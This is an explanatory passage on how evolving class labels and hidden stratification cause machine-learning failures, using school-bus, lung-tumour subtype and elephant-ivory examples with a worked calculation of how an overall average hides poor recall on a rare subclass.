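Labels are often split in practice. *CLEO* (2024) describes a collection of street scenes whose classes grew from 66 to 124, with "billboard" split into advertisements, information signs and shop signs. *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies* (2022), an early paper on the problem, mentions driving datasets that separate school buses from other vehicles. A self-driving car that had learned to keep a certain distance from vehicles could reasonably do the same with a school bus. But if it also applied its usual overtaking policy, it could pass a bus that had stopped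 to let children off.

### When the average hides a subclass

Finally, a model may handle the coarse category well on average while failing on one part of it. A "lung cancer" label, for example, covers solid and subsolid tumours, and a system can learn to recognise one better than the other. Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019) named this problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They found performance differences of up to 20% on medically important subsets, and the affected ones tended to be rare, badly labelled or hard to see.

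Suppose a system recognises 95% of the common kind of tumour and 75% of the rare kind, and one tumour in ten is of the rare kind. Overall it recognises:

$$0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 75\% = 93\%$$

A hospital that saw only the 93% figure might trust the system equally with both kinds. That would apply the union rule to trust, and the trust would be misplaced for patients with the rare kind. The calculation has the same form as the averaging condition.

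Hidden stratification can also lead a model to protect some subclasses less than others, even when it values them equally. For example, a customs system might be instructed to stop all ivory shipments and give the same importance to ivory from both species of African elephant. If it learned mostly from savannah ivory, it may still let more forest ivory through. Someone counting seizures would see an apparent preference for protecting savannah elephants. Raising the value the system assigned to forest ivory wouldn't correct this, because it would still fail to recognise much of it.

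The remedy is to test each subclass separately, but someone must first suspect that the subclasses exist. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) assumes that the subclasses are meaningful groups and not arbitrary sets of examples, since no system can do equally well on every possible subset. Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro found that simple methods of grouping unlabelled cases can help identify the subsets where a system does badly. An expert can then check whether those cases have anything in common.
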